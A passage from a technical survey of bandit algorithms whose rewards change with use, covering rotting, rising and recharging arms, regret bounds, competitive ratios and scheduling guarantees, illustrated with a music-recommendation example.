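The last ten jazz plays are too few to be informative, and the full history includes too many plays from before the listener tired of jazz. The 40-play window gives the lowest bound, so jazz scores 0.65 and the service picks folk. An ordinary upper confidence bound algorithm would use all 200 plays and pick jazz.

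RAW-UCB keeps its chosen arms within $2c(h)$ of the best available reward, half of FEWA's margin. The next table gives the values of the published regret bounds for ten rested arms with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\sigma=0.5$. The values for the sliding-window average assume that the learner knows T and the highest possible reward.

| Algorithm | Bound for 10,000 rounds | Bound for a million rounds |
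|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window average | 6,400 | 156,000 |
| FEWA | 6,500 | 77,000 |
| RAW-UCB | 3,200 | 37,000 |

FEWA's better rate gives it no advantage over 10,000 rounds, and even RAW-UCB's bound allows a loss of 0.32 per round. The proofs use conservative settings. With the proven setting $\alpha=5$, FEWA at round 1,000 would need about 770 recent plays of each of two genres before it could remove the one whose average is 0.3 lower. The experiments used values of $\alpha$ that the theorems don't cover, between 0.03 and 0.1 for FEWA and 1.4 for RAW-UCB.

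Both algorithms also have to keep many averages. In a simulation with ten arms, FEWA took 2,271 seconds, while a version of it that uses only windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on took 7 seconds but had 22% more regret.

### Decline that comes with time

RAW-UCB also works if all arms are restless and decline with time, as news stories do, and the learner doesn't need to know which kind of decline it faces. Past rewards still tend to overestimate future ones. However, the best possible rate is worse, because a restless arm's rewards are lost if the learner doesn't collect them in time. A rested arm keeps its uncollected rewards, so pulling rested arms in the wrong order does no lasting harm. If $V$ limits the total decline, counting only the largest fall among the arms in each round, the regret is of order $(VKT^2)^{1/3}$ up to logarithms. For $V=1$, ten arms and 10,000 rounds, this is 1,000, compared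 with 316 for rested arms.

If the rewards of restless arms could rise as well as fall, a learner would have to keep checking arms that had looked bad. Seznec and colleagues show that any algorithm with the best worst-case rate for such arms must have regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$, even on problems with two arms that never change. RAW-UCB's regret on those problems is only of order $\ln T$, because a rotting arm can't improve after the algorithm stops pulling it.

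RAW-UCB was tested with click rates estimated from a log of Yahoo's front page, using evenings and nights, when clicks on news tended to fall. It had lower regret than FEWA and, once tuned, than a variant of EXP3. It did about as well as an algorithm that detects changes and restarts, but that algorithm requires T as an input and took about ten times as long to run. The click rates fell with the time of day, so the test provides no evidence about boredom from repetition.

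Some arms fall between rested and restless. For example, a listener who tires of one song may also tire of others by the same artist. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) lets a pull of one arm change the rewards of connected arms, and proves that RAW-UCB has sublinear regret if the arms form separate groups and the rewards within each group decline together. The regret bound improves with more groups, since each arm's reward then depends more on its own pulls.

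Mixing rested and restless arms can make learning impossible. In the earlier 20-round example, the album gives a reward of 1 per play but may wear out after ten plays, and the news gives 0.5 per play for the first ten rounds. The learner must decide how many of those ten rounds, $n$, to play the news before it can know whether the album will last. If the album lasts, each news play loses 0.5, so the regret is at least $n/2$. If the album wears out, the regret is at least $(10-n)/2$, because the learner can't recover the news rewards it missed. The best compromise is $n=5$, which still risks a regret of 2.5, the $T/8$ mentioned earlier.

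The rewards in this example have no noise, and the result holds even if the learner knows exactly when the news will expire. RAW-UCB's guarantees therefore don't extend to a service that offers both news and albums.

### Very large catalogues

A regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ is no use for a catalogue of a million songs, because the service can't play each song once in 10,000 rounds. In *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits*, Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2022) assume an unlimited supply of arms. A fresh arm's expected reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each pull lowers it by at most $\varrho$. They measure regret against a reward of 1 in every round, since some unused arm always has an expected reward close to 1.

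The algorithm keeps pulling an arm as long as an upper confidence bound on its current reward is at least $1-\delta$. The bound is calculated as if the reward fell by $\varrho$ with every pull. When the bound drops below $1-\delta$, the algorithm discards the arm for good and tries a new one.

If $\varrho=0.001$ and $\delta=0.1$, the service has to try about ten songs to find one above 0.9, and a song that starts near 1 stays above 0.9 for about 100 plays. Searching therefore loses about 10 units of reward per 100 plays, or 0.1 per round, and accepting songs below 1 loses up to another 0.1. In general, searching loses about $\varrho/\delta^2$ per round and accepting songs below 1 loses about $\delta$. The two losses are about equal when $\delta=\varrho^{1/3}$.

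Kim and colleagues prove that the regret is of order

$$\max\big(\varrho^{1/3}T,\ \sqrt{T}\big)$$

up to logarithms, and that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. For 10,000 rounds, the decline starts to matter once $\varrho$ exceeds $T^{-3/2}$, or one in a million. At $\varrho=0.001$, the regret is of order 1,000. If the algorithm doesn't know $\varrho$, the second term in their guarantee rises from $\sqrt{T}$ to $T^{3/4}$.

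Declining rewards make learning harder when the supply of arms is unlimited, but not when the set of arms is fixed. This is partly because the learner is compared with a greedy policy that has full knowledge of the rewards. In a small set, even that policy eventually runs out of good arms. With an unlimited supply, it can always switch to another good arm, while the learner has to search for one each time a good arm's reward drops too far.

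A limit on the decline per pull excludes listeners who suddenly get sick of a song. *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2024) instead limits the total decline $V$ over all pulls. Its algorithm combines the threshold with a window chosen in much the same way as in RAW-UCB, and has regret of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when this rate exceeds $\sqrt{T}$. With $V=10$ and 10,000 rounds, the rate is again 1,000. Good songs may also be rarer than the uniform distribution implies. If the chance that a fresh song is within $x$ of the maximum is proportional to $x^3$ instead of $x$, the rate becomes $V^{1/5}T^{4/5}$, or about 2,500.

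### Boredom that never fades

In the rested model, a listener who has tired of jazz will be just as tired of it after a year without hearing any. This assumption may be reasonable for a crossword she has solved or a mystery whose ending she knows, but for music it is doubtful over periods longer than an evening.

If enjoyment recovers, past rewards can underestimate an arm's current reward. Suppose the listener from the RAW-UCB example regains her interest in jazz soon after round 1,000 and would now finish 90% of jazz tracks. The 40 plays from her bored period still lower jazz's score. If she continues to finish 60% of folk tracks and no other genre scores higher, the service plays about 1,000 more folk tracks before it tries jazz again.

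When arms recover with rest, or satiation builds up and fades gradually, the greedy policy is no longer optimal in general, even if the service knows exactly how much the listener currently enjoys each genre. The service also has to decide how long to wait before it plays a genre again.

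## Learning when each use raises an arm's reward

A solver gets better at one setter's crosswords with practice, and a listener may start to enjoy opera only after hearing a good deal of it. Such arms reverse the inequalities of the rotting model, so the expected rewards of successive pulls satisfy

$$\mu_i(1)\le\mu_i(2)\le\mu_i(3)\le\dots$$

These arms are still rested. Heidari and colleagues, who studied them alongside rotting arms, called them improving. Later work often calls them rising and usually also assumes diminishing gains, meaning that each gain $\gamma_i(n)=\mu_i(n+1)-\mu_i(n)$ is no larger than the one before it.

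In most of this literature, an arm's reward rises because the arm improves with training, rather than because a user develops a taste for it. In *Stochastic Rising Bandits*, Metelli, Trovò and colleagues (2022) consider the problem of deciding which of several learning algorithms should get more computing time.

### Committing to one arm

A learner that knows the curves should pick one arm and pull it in every round. To see why, let $\bar\mu_i(n)$ be the average of arm $i$'s first $n$ rewards. This average can't fall as $n$ grows, because each new reward is at least as high as all the earlier ones. If a plan pulls arm $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, and these numbers add up to $T$, it collects

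$$\sum_i n_i\,\bar\mu_i(n_i)\;\le\;\sum_i n_i\,\bar\mu_i(T)\;\le\;T\max_i\bar\mu_i(T).$$

The last expression is the reward from pulling only the arm with the highest average over $T$ pulls. Heidari and colleagues first proved this result, which doesn't require diminishing gains.

The best arm depends on the horizon. In the earlier example, genre B, the acquired taste, beats genre A, whose reward is constant, only if the listener stays for at least ten rounds. Even a learner that knows every reward curve therefore needs to know the horizon to choose the best arm, whereas for rotting arms the greedy policy is optimal for any horizon.

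*Mitigating Disparity while Maximizing Reward* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) describes the same conflict in education and employment. An institution that gives opportunities to whoever performs best now will favour people whose talent shows early, and late bloomers will never get the practice that would have put them ahead.

Playing one genre forever is implausible advice for a music service, because the model leaves out the kind of boredom that Lévy-Garboua and colleagues found. The model fits skills better, or the early stage of a taste, when familiarity still adds more enjoyment than repetition takes away.

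### Why a large loss is unavoidable

Suppose there are 100 rounds and two arms, and each arm gives $n/100$ on its $n$-th pull up to the 50th. After that, one arm keeps rising at the same rate while the other stays at 0.5. The learner knows all this except which arm is which.

| What the learner does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Pulls the arm that keeps rising throughout | 50.5 |
| Pulls the arm that stops rising throughout | 37.75 |
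| Pulls the arm that stops rising 51 times, then switches | 25.5 |
| Alternates between the arms | 25.5 |

The two arms give identical rewards for their first 50 pulls. A learner that starts on the worse arm finds out on the 51st pull, when it gets 0.5 instead of 0.51. It is then too late to switch, because the other arm would start from 0.01 and give 12.25 in total over the remaining 49 rounds, while staying gives 24.5.

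The learner can do no better on average than to choose an arm by a coin toss and stay with it, because only one arm can get more than half of the 100 pulls. If the other arm is the one that keeps rising, the learner never gets a reward above 0.5 and collects at most 37.75. The coin toss gives 44.1 on average, an expected loss of about 6.4.

If the horizon is $T$ and the arms give $n/T$, the expected loss is about $T/16$. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the horizon, even with only two arms, no noise and diminishing gains. *Rising Rested Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) proves a similar lower bound with the smaller constant 1/64.

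Without diminishing gains, the learner can do even worse. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) describes a case where one arm gives 0 for its first $T/2$ pulls and 1 from then on, while the others always give 0. The learner can't tell the good arm from the others until it has spent half its time on that arm.

Heidari and colleagues nevertheless give an algorithm with sublinear regret for arms with diminishing gains. The results are compatible because they fix the curves and let the horizon grow, while the hard example stretches the curves along with the horizon. Suppose the two arms still gain 0.01 per pull, up to limits of 1 and 0.5, but there are now 10,000 rounds. A learner that starts on the wrong arm and switches after 51 pulls loses about 38 of a possible total reward of 9,950. Any fixed bounded curve eventually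 flattens, but the learner doesn't know whether this will happen early enough to leave time for a switch.

### Extrapolating the latest gain

Past rewards are optimistic estimates for rotting arms, but for rising arms they are underestimates, and a learner that relied on them would abandon every slow starter. Metelli and colleagues therefore extrapolate. If the learner has pulled arm $i$ $N_i$ times and gains diminish, no later gain can exceed the latest one, so the arm's reward on its $t$-th pull is at most

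$$\mu_i(N_i)+(t-N_i)\,\big[\mu_i(N_i)-\mu_i(N_i-1)\big].$$

In each round $t$, their algorithm, R-ed-UCB, pulls the arm with the highest bound. This bound is the highest reward the arm could give by then if the learner had pulled it in every round.

Suppose that before round 61 the service has played jazz 40 times and opera 20 times. Jazz now gives a reward of 0.70, and its last play raised that by 0.002, so its bound is 0.70 + 21 × 0.002 = 0.74. Opera gives 0.30, but its last play raised that by 0.015, so its bound is 0.30 + 41 × 0.015 = 0.92, and the service plays opera. If opera then stops improving, its bound drops to 0.30 at once and the service returns to jazz.

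In the 100-round example, extrapolation does not help. Both arms have a bound of $t/100$ until one stops rising, and a learner that breaks these ties by alternating collects 25.5, less than it would get by staying on the wrong arm.

With exact rewards, the regret of R-ed-UCB is at most

$$2K+K\,T^{q}\sum_{n=1}^{\lceil T/K\rceil-1}\max_i\gamma_i(n)^q$$

for every $q$ between 0 and 1. The sum measures how long the arms go on rising noticeably. If gains shrink exponentially, the bound is of order $K\ln T$. If the $n$-th gain is at most $1/n^c$ with $c>1$, it is of order $KT^{1/c}$ up to a logarithm. For $c\le 1$ it is linear. With ten arms and gains of at most $1/n^2$, the best choice of $q$ gives a bound of about 6,000 for 10,000 rounds and 111,000 for a million. In the 100-round example, the bound is 102 for every $q$, twice the reward of the best policy. Fiandri and colleagues show that some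 dependence on this sum is unavoidable, since for two arms the worst-case regret is at least $T^q/8$ times the sum over the whole horizon.

### What noise adds

Noise makes extrapolation much harder, because a small error in the gain grows with the distance over which the learner projects it. R-ed-UCB estimates the gain by subtracting the average of the $h$ rewards before last from the average of the last $h$ and dividing by $h$. The averages have errors of order $1/\sqrt h$, so the gain has an error of order $1/h^{3/2}$. To keep its estimate optimistic, the algorithm adds the margin

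$$\sigma\,(t-N_i+h-1)\sqrt{\frac{10\,\alpha\ln t}{h^3}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $\alpha$ must exceed 2.

If the service has played opera 200 times by round 1,000 and uses a window of $h=50$, with $\sigma=0.5$, the margin is about 14, although no expected reward exceeds 1. The margin becomes informative only when the window contains on the order of $T^{2/3}$ rewards, and collecting that many from every arm adds a term of order $KT^{2/3}$ to the regret, up to a logarithmic factor.

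Fiandri and colleagues prove that the $T^{2/3}$ term is unavoidable. Roughly, an arm whose reward rises by $1/T$ with each pull improves by one unit over the horizon, but noise hides that rise for about the first $T^{2/3}$ pulls. The learner has to make those pulls even though the arm may turn out to be worthless. If two arms can also have identical curves for the first $T^\beta$ pulls, the lower bound is of order $T^\beta+T^{2/3}$, so sublinear regret is impossible when $\beta=1$, as in the 100-round example. For 10,000 rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is about 464, while the corresponding factor for rested rotting arms is $\sqrt T=100$.

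Metelli and colleagues tested R-ed-UCB on 15 simulated arms over 200,000 rounds. It came second to a version of Thompson sampling that uses only recent data and has no guarantee for arms whose rewards rise with use. R-ed-UCB did best over the long run in a two-arm problem where it becomes clear only late which arm is better. It also did best at choosing among seven text classifiers that were still learning from film reviews during the test. None of the tests involved people whose tastes or skills were changing.

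### Thompson sampling for late bloomers

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean reward, draws one value from each, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For an arm with $s$ finished tracks and $f$ skipped ones, this can be a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $f+1$. If the listener skips most of her first opera tracks, opera's draws will be low and the service may hardly play it again.

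The algorithms in *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2025) therefore start by pulling every arm a fixed number of times, and can optionally discard old rewards. Their regret bounds depend on how many pulls the best arm needs before its average reward exceeds the average that every other arm would reach over the whole horizon. For genres A and B this number is 10 for any horizon of at least ten rounds, so these pulls take up a smaller share of a longer horizon. In the 100-round example it is 75, and it grows in proportion to the horizon if the curves stretch with it.

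This analysis doesn't assume diminishing gains, so it also covers a taste that develops slowly at first and then quickly. But the designer has to choose the length of the opening phase, and the right length depends on reward curves that are still unknown.

### Guaranteeing a share of the best reward

Because regret can be linear for any learner, researchers instead use the competitive ratio, which is the best possible reward divided by the learner's. Two hard problems show that this ratio is at least of order $K$ for deterministic learners and $\sqrt K$ for randomized ones.

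Suppose there are 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, and each arm gives a reward of $n/10{,}000$ on its $n$-th pull until it stops rising. All but one arm stop rising after 100 pulls, at 0.01. A deterministic learner that sees every arm stop there pulls at least one arm no more than 100 times. In the worst case, that is the arm that would have kept rising. The learner then collects at most about 100, or 2% of the 5,000 that the best arm offers. Patil and colleagues use this argument to prove that, with $K$ arms, the best total reward can be $K/2$ times the learner's.

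Patil and colleagues also give a deterministic algorithm whose ratio is of order $K$, the best possible rate, and which does not need the horizon in advance. It keeps pulling an arm until the arm stops improving, so arms that improve late can still reach their highest reward if there is enough time. They stress that this needs no separate fairness rule, because it also benefits the learner's own reward. Rotating through the arms is much worse, with a ratio of order $K^2$. With 100 arms and 10,000 pulls, each arm gets 100 pulls, and if only one arm ever gives a reward, the learner collects about 0.01% of the best total.

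A randomized learner does better because a worst-case problem can't be designed around the arms it will neglect. In Blum and Ravichandran's hard problem, the arms' rewards rise for longer, up to $T/\sqrt K=1{,}000$ pulls, and then all but one stop at 0.1. The learner has time to take about ten of the 100 arms past that point, so it has about a 10% chance of finding the one that keeps rising. Otherwise it collects at most 950. Even if it received the full 5,000 whenever it found that arm, its average would be about 27% of the best total reward. In general, no learner can guarantee a share above $3/\sqrt K$.

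Their algorithm, random round robin, comes within a constant factor of this limit if it knows the horizon and the final reward $m$ of the best arm:

1. It picks an untried arm at random.
2. It keeps pulling that arm as long as the $n$-th reward is at least $mn/T$.
3. When the reward falls below this line, it drops the arm for good and picks another.

When gains diminish, the best arm's curve never falls below the straight line from zero to its final reward, so the algorithm never drops it. An arm dropped after $n$ pulls has already earned roughly $mn^2/(2T)$ or more. Bad arms that last a long time therefore earn a reasonable amount, while those dropped early leave time to draw more arms. The worst case is in between, when each arm lasts about $T/\sqrt K$ pulls.

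Blum and Ravichandran prove a share of at least $1/(8\sqrt K)$ when the horizon is at least $2K$ rounds. For 100 arms this is only 1.25%, below the 2% ceiling for deterministic learners. The guarantee exceeds the deterministic ceiling for the same number of arms only when there are more than 256. A rule designed for the worst case can also do badly on problems that look easy. In the earlier example with two arms and 100 rounds, random round robin ends with 25.5 if it starts on the wrong arm, which it leaves after 51 pulls. It averages 38 overall, while choosing an arm by coin toss and never switching averages 44.1.

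If the learner doesn't know $m$, it can spend half its time estimating $m$ by pulling each arm $T/(2K)$ times. The highest of the arms' latest rewards is a lower limit for $m$, and extrapolating their latest gains gives an upper limit at most $2K$ times the lower one. For 100 arms that is a factor of 200, or about eight doublings, so a random guess among these is within a factor of two of $m$ about one time in eight. In general, guessing worsens the guarantee by a factor of order $\ln K$. These results assume exact rewards, but an appendix to the thesis *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (Ravichandran, 2026) extends the algorithms to noisy ones.

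The guaranteed share is an average over the algorithm's random choices, and a single run can do much worse. Ravichandran considers 100 arms, where the rewards of all but one stop rising at 0.02, after $2T/K$ pulls. The learner can pull at most half of the arms past that point, so with a probability of at least one half it never gets a reward above 0.02. A service with many users could accept those odds if it cared only about its total reward, but many users would get almost nothing.

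### Arms that gain most of their reward early

The worst cases above all contain an arm that rises in a straight line. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* obtains larger shares by assuming that every arm satisfies

$$\mu_i(n)\ge\mu_i(T)\left(\frac nT\right)^{\beta}$$

for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With $\beta=1$, this holds for every arm with diminishing gains. With $\beta=0.5$, an arm must reach half of its final reward within the first quarter of the horizon.

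The algorithm is random round robin with the higher threshold $m(n/T)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is slightly above $\beta$. It drops bad arms sooner and still keeps the best one. The ratio of the best reward to the learner's falls from order $\sqrt K$ to nearly $K^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$, and a lower bound shows that this exponent can't be improved. For 100 arms and $\beta=0.5$, $\sqrt K$ is 10 and $K^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$ is about 4.6.

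A designer who doesn't know $\beta$ can choose the $\alpha$ that worked best on similar past problems. In a test on learning curves from 27 datasets, with 22 methods as arms, the best $\alpha$ varied, but for most datasets the choice made little difference compared with the noise.

### Finding the best arm

In some applications only the final choice matters, for example when a team trains several models and will deploy one. Making this choice is called best-arm identification, and the best arm is the one with the highest reward on its $T$-th pull. The same paper gives a method that keeps a range for each arm's final reward, from the arm's latest reward up to the value extrapolated from its latest gain. At each step it pulls the arm with the widest range, and it commits to an arm once that arm's range lies entirely above all the others.

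Suppose $T=100$. After 30 pulls, one model scores 0.60 and gained 0.001 on the last one, so its final score lies between 0.60 and 0.67. After 20 pulls, another scores 0.20 and gained 0.004 on the last one, so its 80 remaining pulls can raise its score to at most 0.52. The team can stop training the second model.

If no arm has won by a set deadline, such as half the horizon, the method switches to random round robin. Combining the two approaches helps because each succeeds in cases where the other fails. Confidence-bound methods spread their pulls evenly while all arms look alike, and they may end up with an arm whose final reward is only $1/K$ of the best arm's. Random round robin can miss an arm that gives 1 from its first pull, because it may spend the whole horizon on two arms whose rewards never exceed 0.5.

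### When one pull advances several arms

Learning to enjoy one opera probably makes the next one easier to enjoy. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering*, discussed earlier for rotting arms, can also model this effect by linking arms. An arm's reward depends on how often the learner has pulled that arm or any arm linked to it. Without links, the arms are rested. If every arm is linked to every other, each pull advances all of them, so their rewards depend only on the round and the arms are restless.

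For restless rising arms, the greedy policy is optimal because the learner's choices don't affect later rewards. Metelli and colleagues give the example of a trainer whose athletes all improve in training, and who can send the current best athlete to each competition.

Between these extremes, suppose the arms form separate groups, and pulling one arm counts as a pull of every arm in its group. The earlier argument about averages then applies to groups instead of arms, so the best policy commits to one group and always pulls the arm in it with the highest current reward. For example, suppose film music and opera form one group and folk forms another. Film music always gives 0.4, and folk always gives 0.6. Opera gives 0 until the listener has heard ten pieces from its group, and 1 after that. Over 20 rounds, folk alone gives 12, opera alone gives 10, and ten rounds of film music followed by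 ten of opera give 14.

Links can also greatly reduce the reward lost while learning, because using the wrong arm still raises the right arm's reward. If the two arms in the 100-round example are linked, a learner that starts on the wrong arm finds this out in round 51 and switches to an arm that already gives 0.52. It loses 0.01 in total reward, compared with 12.75 without the link.

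## Scheduling arms that recover with rest

The expected reward $p_i(\tau)$ of a recharging arm never falls as the time $\tau$ since its last pull grows. $\tau=1$ if the service pulled the arm in the previous round.

Suppose arm A gives 0.6 if the service used it in the previous round and 1.0 after at least one round's rest, while arm B always gives 0.5. The greedy policy starts with A and stays with it because 0.6 is more than 0.5, so it gets 0.6 per round after the first. Alternating between the arms gives an average of (1.0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 per round. Repeating A gains 0.1 over playing B now but loses 0.4 in the next round, when A gives 0.6 instead of the 1.0 it would have given after a rest.

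The Whittle index accounts for this loss. A's index is 1.0 after a rest and 0.2 right after a pull, while B's is always 0.5, so choosing the arm with the higher index means pulling B every other round. With more arms, the main difficulty is fitting their schedules together.

### Why planning is hard even with known rewards

In the simplest form of recovery, an arm is either unavailable or fully recovered. *Blocking Bandits* (Basu, Sen and colleagues, 2019) studies a model in which arm $i$ has a fixed mean reward $\mu_i$, but the learner can pull it at most once in any $D_i$ consecutive rounds.

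Suppose three songs each give a reward of 1, and the service can play them at most once every two, four and four rounds, respectively. The order 1, 2, 1, 3 then fills every round. If the limits are two, three and six rounds instead, the songs' maximum shares of the rounds still add up to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, but no order fills every round, because songs 1 and 2 would eventually fall in the same round, like the two songs in the discussion of Whittle's relaxation. The service can then fill at most seven rounds out of eight, with the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 and a pause.

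Deciding whether such a schedule exists is called pinwheel scheduling. Given a number $a_i$ for each arm, the problem is to determine whether some schedule includes arm $i$ at least once in every $a_i$ consecutive rounds. If the shares $1/a_i$ sum to 1 and such a schedule exists, blocking arms with $D_i=a_i$ can fill every round, so any method that finds the best sequence for blocking arms also solves these pinwheel problems. Basu and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can find the best sequence in pseudo-polynomial time (polynomial in the values of the input numbers) unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

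Planning is also hard when arms recover gradually. In *Stochastic Bandits with Delay-Dependent Payoffs*, Cella and Cesa-Bianchi (2020) prove that planning is NP-hard when a recent pull only reduces an arm's reward. Laforgue and colleagues show that even finding the best repeating cycle is NP-hard in their model. Researchers therefore look for fast methods that guarantee a fraction of the best possible reward.

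### The greedy policy for blocking arms

With blocking arms, the greedy policy pulls the available arm with the highest mean reward. Basu and colleagues prove that its long-run reward is at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible. A short argument gives the same share:

1. Order the arms from highest to lowest mean reward, and let $F_j$ be the share of rounds in which the greedy policy pulls one of the top $j$. In the other rounds none of these is available, so the policy pulls arm $j+1$ whenever it can. That is at least one in $D_{j+1}$ of those rounds.
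2. The share of rounds left over therefore shrinks by a factor of at most $1-1/D_{j+1}$ with each further arm. If $S_j$ is the sum of $1/D_i$ over the top $j$ arms, this gives
$$F_j\ \ge\ 1-\prod_{i\le j}\Big(1-\frac1{D_i}\Big)\ \ge\ 1-e^{-S_j}.$$
3. No policy can give the top $j$ arms a share above $S_j$ or above 1, and $1-e^{-S_j}$ is at least 63% of the smaller of these. Since this holds for every $j$, the greedy policy also gets at least 63% of the best total reward.

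The worst example that Basu and colleagues give is milder. Songs 1 and 2 each give a reward of 1 but need three rounds of rest, song 3 gives 0.98 and needs one round, and a filler track gives 0. The greedy policy plays songs 1, 2 and 3 and then has only the filler left, so it earns 2.98 every four rounds. That is 75% of the 3.96 earned by playing song 3 between the other two, in the order 1, 3, 2, 3.

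Ranking available arms by reward divided by the required gap $D_i$ can do much worse than ranking them by reward alone. Suppose ten songs give a reward of 1 and can each be played every tenth round, while another song gives 0.11 and is always available. The ten songs score 0.10 each and the other scores 0.11, so the rule always plays the weaker song and collects 11% of the reward from rotating through the ten.

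### Planning for gradual recovery

When arms recover gradually, how much reward the greedy policy is guaranteed to earn depends on the shape of the recovery curves. A curve is concave if each additional round of rest adds no more reward than the one before, counting from a reward of 0 at $\tau=0$. Arm A's curve is concave because its reward rises by 0.6 and then by 0.4. If the curves are concave, the greedy policy earns at least half of the best possible reward, a result that Laforgue and colleagues attribute to Kleinberg and Immorlica. Without concavity, it can earn close to none of the best possible reward, as when song C gives almost nothing on a repeat.

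*Recharging Bandits* (Kleinberg and Immorlica, 2018) presents approximation algorithms for concave curves. The scheme starts from a relaxation that ignores collisions and sets only each arm's share of the rounds. Up to a share of one half, every play of A can follow a rest, so each adds 1.0. Beyond that, each extra play adds only 0.2, because it also removes the rest before another play. A play of B adds 0.5. The best division gives each arm half of the rounds and yields an average of 0.75 per round.

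Interleaved rounding then turns the shares into a schedule. The planner gives each arm a random starting time, marks later times at intervals of one over the arm's share, and pulls the arms in the order of their marks. With shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, one draw might put song 1 at times 0.6, 2.6 and 4.6, song 2 at 1.5 and 4.5, and song 3 at 5.4. The order is then 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 3, repeating every six rounds. Every song gets its intended share, but song 2 returns after two rounds and then after four, instead of every three.

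Concave rewards limit the loss from uneven spacing. Suppose song 2 gives 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95 after two, three and four rounds. Alternating gaps of two and four rounds gives an average of 0.85 per play, compared with 0.90 for playing it every three rounds. If the song were instead blocked until three rounds had passed, the half of its plays that come after two rounds would be impossible.

A shift of one round matters most for arms with short gaps, so the scheme searches through schedules for the few arms with large shares and interleaves the rest. It guarantees a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimal reward for any chosen $\varepsilon$, but its running time is doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon$, as Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021) point out in *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards*. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, an expression such as $2^{2^{1/\varepsilon}}$ has more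 than 300 digits.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues require only that the curves never fall and stay bounded, not that they are concave. To compute a plan, they also assume that each arm recovers fully within a finite time. They pull each selected arm at a fixed interval, and use powers of two to make the intervals fit together. The planner can stagger intervals of 2, 4, 8 and so on so that no two arms fall in the same round, as long as the fractions of rounds they use add up to at most 1. In the earlier example, rounding 2, 3 and 6 up to 2, 4 and 8 gives the best schedule, which fills seven of every eight rounds. In other cases, rounding up can nearly double an arm's interval.

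Papadigenopoulos and colleagues get a better guarantee with a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Let $x_{i,\tau}$ be the share of rounds in which the service pulls arm $i$ exactly $\tau$ rounds after its previous pull. With at most $M$ pulls per round, the program is

$$\max\sum_{i,\tau}p_i(\tau)\,x_{i,\tau}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i,\tau}x_{i,\tau}\le M,\qquad \sum_\tau \tau\,x_{i,\tau}\le 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

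The last constraint holds because a pull after a gap of $\tau$ uses up $\tau$ rounds of that arm's time. Because the program has one constraint per arm plus the limit on pulls, it has an optimal solution in which every arm in use has a single ideal gap $\tau_i$, except for at most one arm that mixes two gaps. The ideal gap is 2 for both A and B. Gradual recovery thus nearly reduces to blocking, with $\tau_i$ in place of $D_i$.

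The algorithm picks one gap at random for the exceptional arm and gives every arm a random starting round. Each arm becomes a candidate every $\tau_i$ rounds from its starting round, and the service pulls the best candidates, up to $M$ per round. If a candidate isn't pulled, it will have rested longer by its next turn, so its reward will be at least as high. For songs with gaps of 2, 3 and 6, the chance that a given round has a candidate is 1 − (1/2)(2/3)(5/6) = 0.72. In the worst case with $M=1$, the algorithm's expected long-run reward is $1-1/e$ of the best possible.

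| Recovery curves | Method | Guaranteed long-run share with one pull per round |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Greedy policy | 63% |
| Concave | Greedy policy | 50% |
| Concave | Kleinberg and Immorlica's scheme | Any share below 100%, at a steep cost in computing time |
| Any that never fall | Simchi-Levi and colleagues' fixed intervals | 25% |
| Any that never fall | Papadigenopoulos and colleagues' random starts | 63% in expectation |

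The 25% figure for the earlier method comes from Papadigenopoulos and colleagues. Simchi-Levi and colleagues themselves state it as 1/4 in one place and 1/2 in another.

Collisions matter less when the service can make several pulls per round. With $M$ pulls per round, the guarantee for random starts is $1-M^M/(e^M M!)$, which is 87% for $M=10$ and 94% for $M=50$. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of a live-streaming host who promotes about 50 of 500 products in each session. A product sells less if she also promoted it the day before.

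A music service with one slot and ten genres can't rely on large numbers, but its problem is small enough for a computer to search for the best short cycle if each genre recovers within a few rounds. The service can then compare that cycle's reward with the value of the linear program, which no policy can exceed.

### Learning the recovery curves

When the rewards are unknown, blocking can make learning easier. The UCB Greedy algorithm of Basu and colleagues pulls the available arm with the highest upper confidence bound. The best arm is unavailable for a while after each pull, so the learner has to try others, which Basu and colleagues call free exploration. Suppose there are 20 songs, and the service can play each one at most once every ten rounds. The best policy rotates through the top ten, so the learner has to identify those ten but doesn't have to rank them.

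For fixed gaps between the arms' means, the algorithm's regret against the greedy planner grows only logarithmically in $T$, and Basu and colleagues prove that no reasonable algorithm can achieve slower growth when all $D_i$ are equal. However, the constants in the regret bound are large. For 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.1, each pair of arms that the learner has to tell apart can add about 2,900 to the bound. The greedy planner is also only approximately optimal. In the example with the filler track, a learner with no regret against it still earns a quarter less than the best possible reward.

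When arms recover gradually, the learner has to estimate whole recovery curves. To find out how much a listener enjoys jazz after 20 rounds without it, the service has to wait 20 rounds for a single noisy observation. Simchi-Levi and colleagues combine upper confidence bounds with their periodic planner and obtain regret of order $K\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, against the share that the planner guarantees. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, $K\sqrt T$ is 1,000. Papadigenopoulos and colleagues take a simpler approach, estimating the curves in an opening phase and then committing to a plan.

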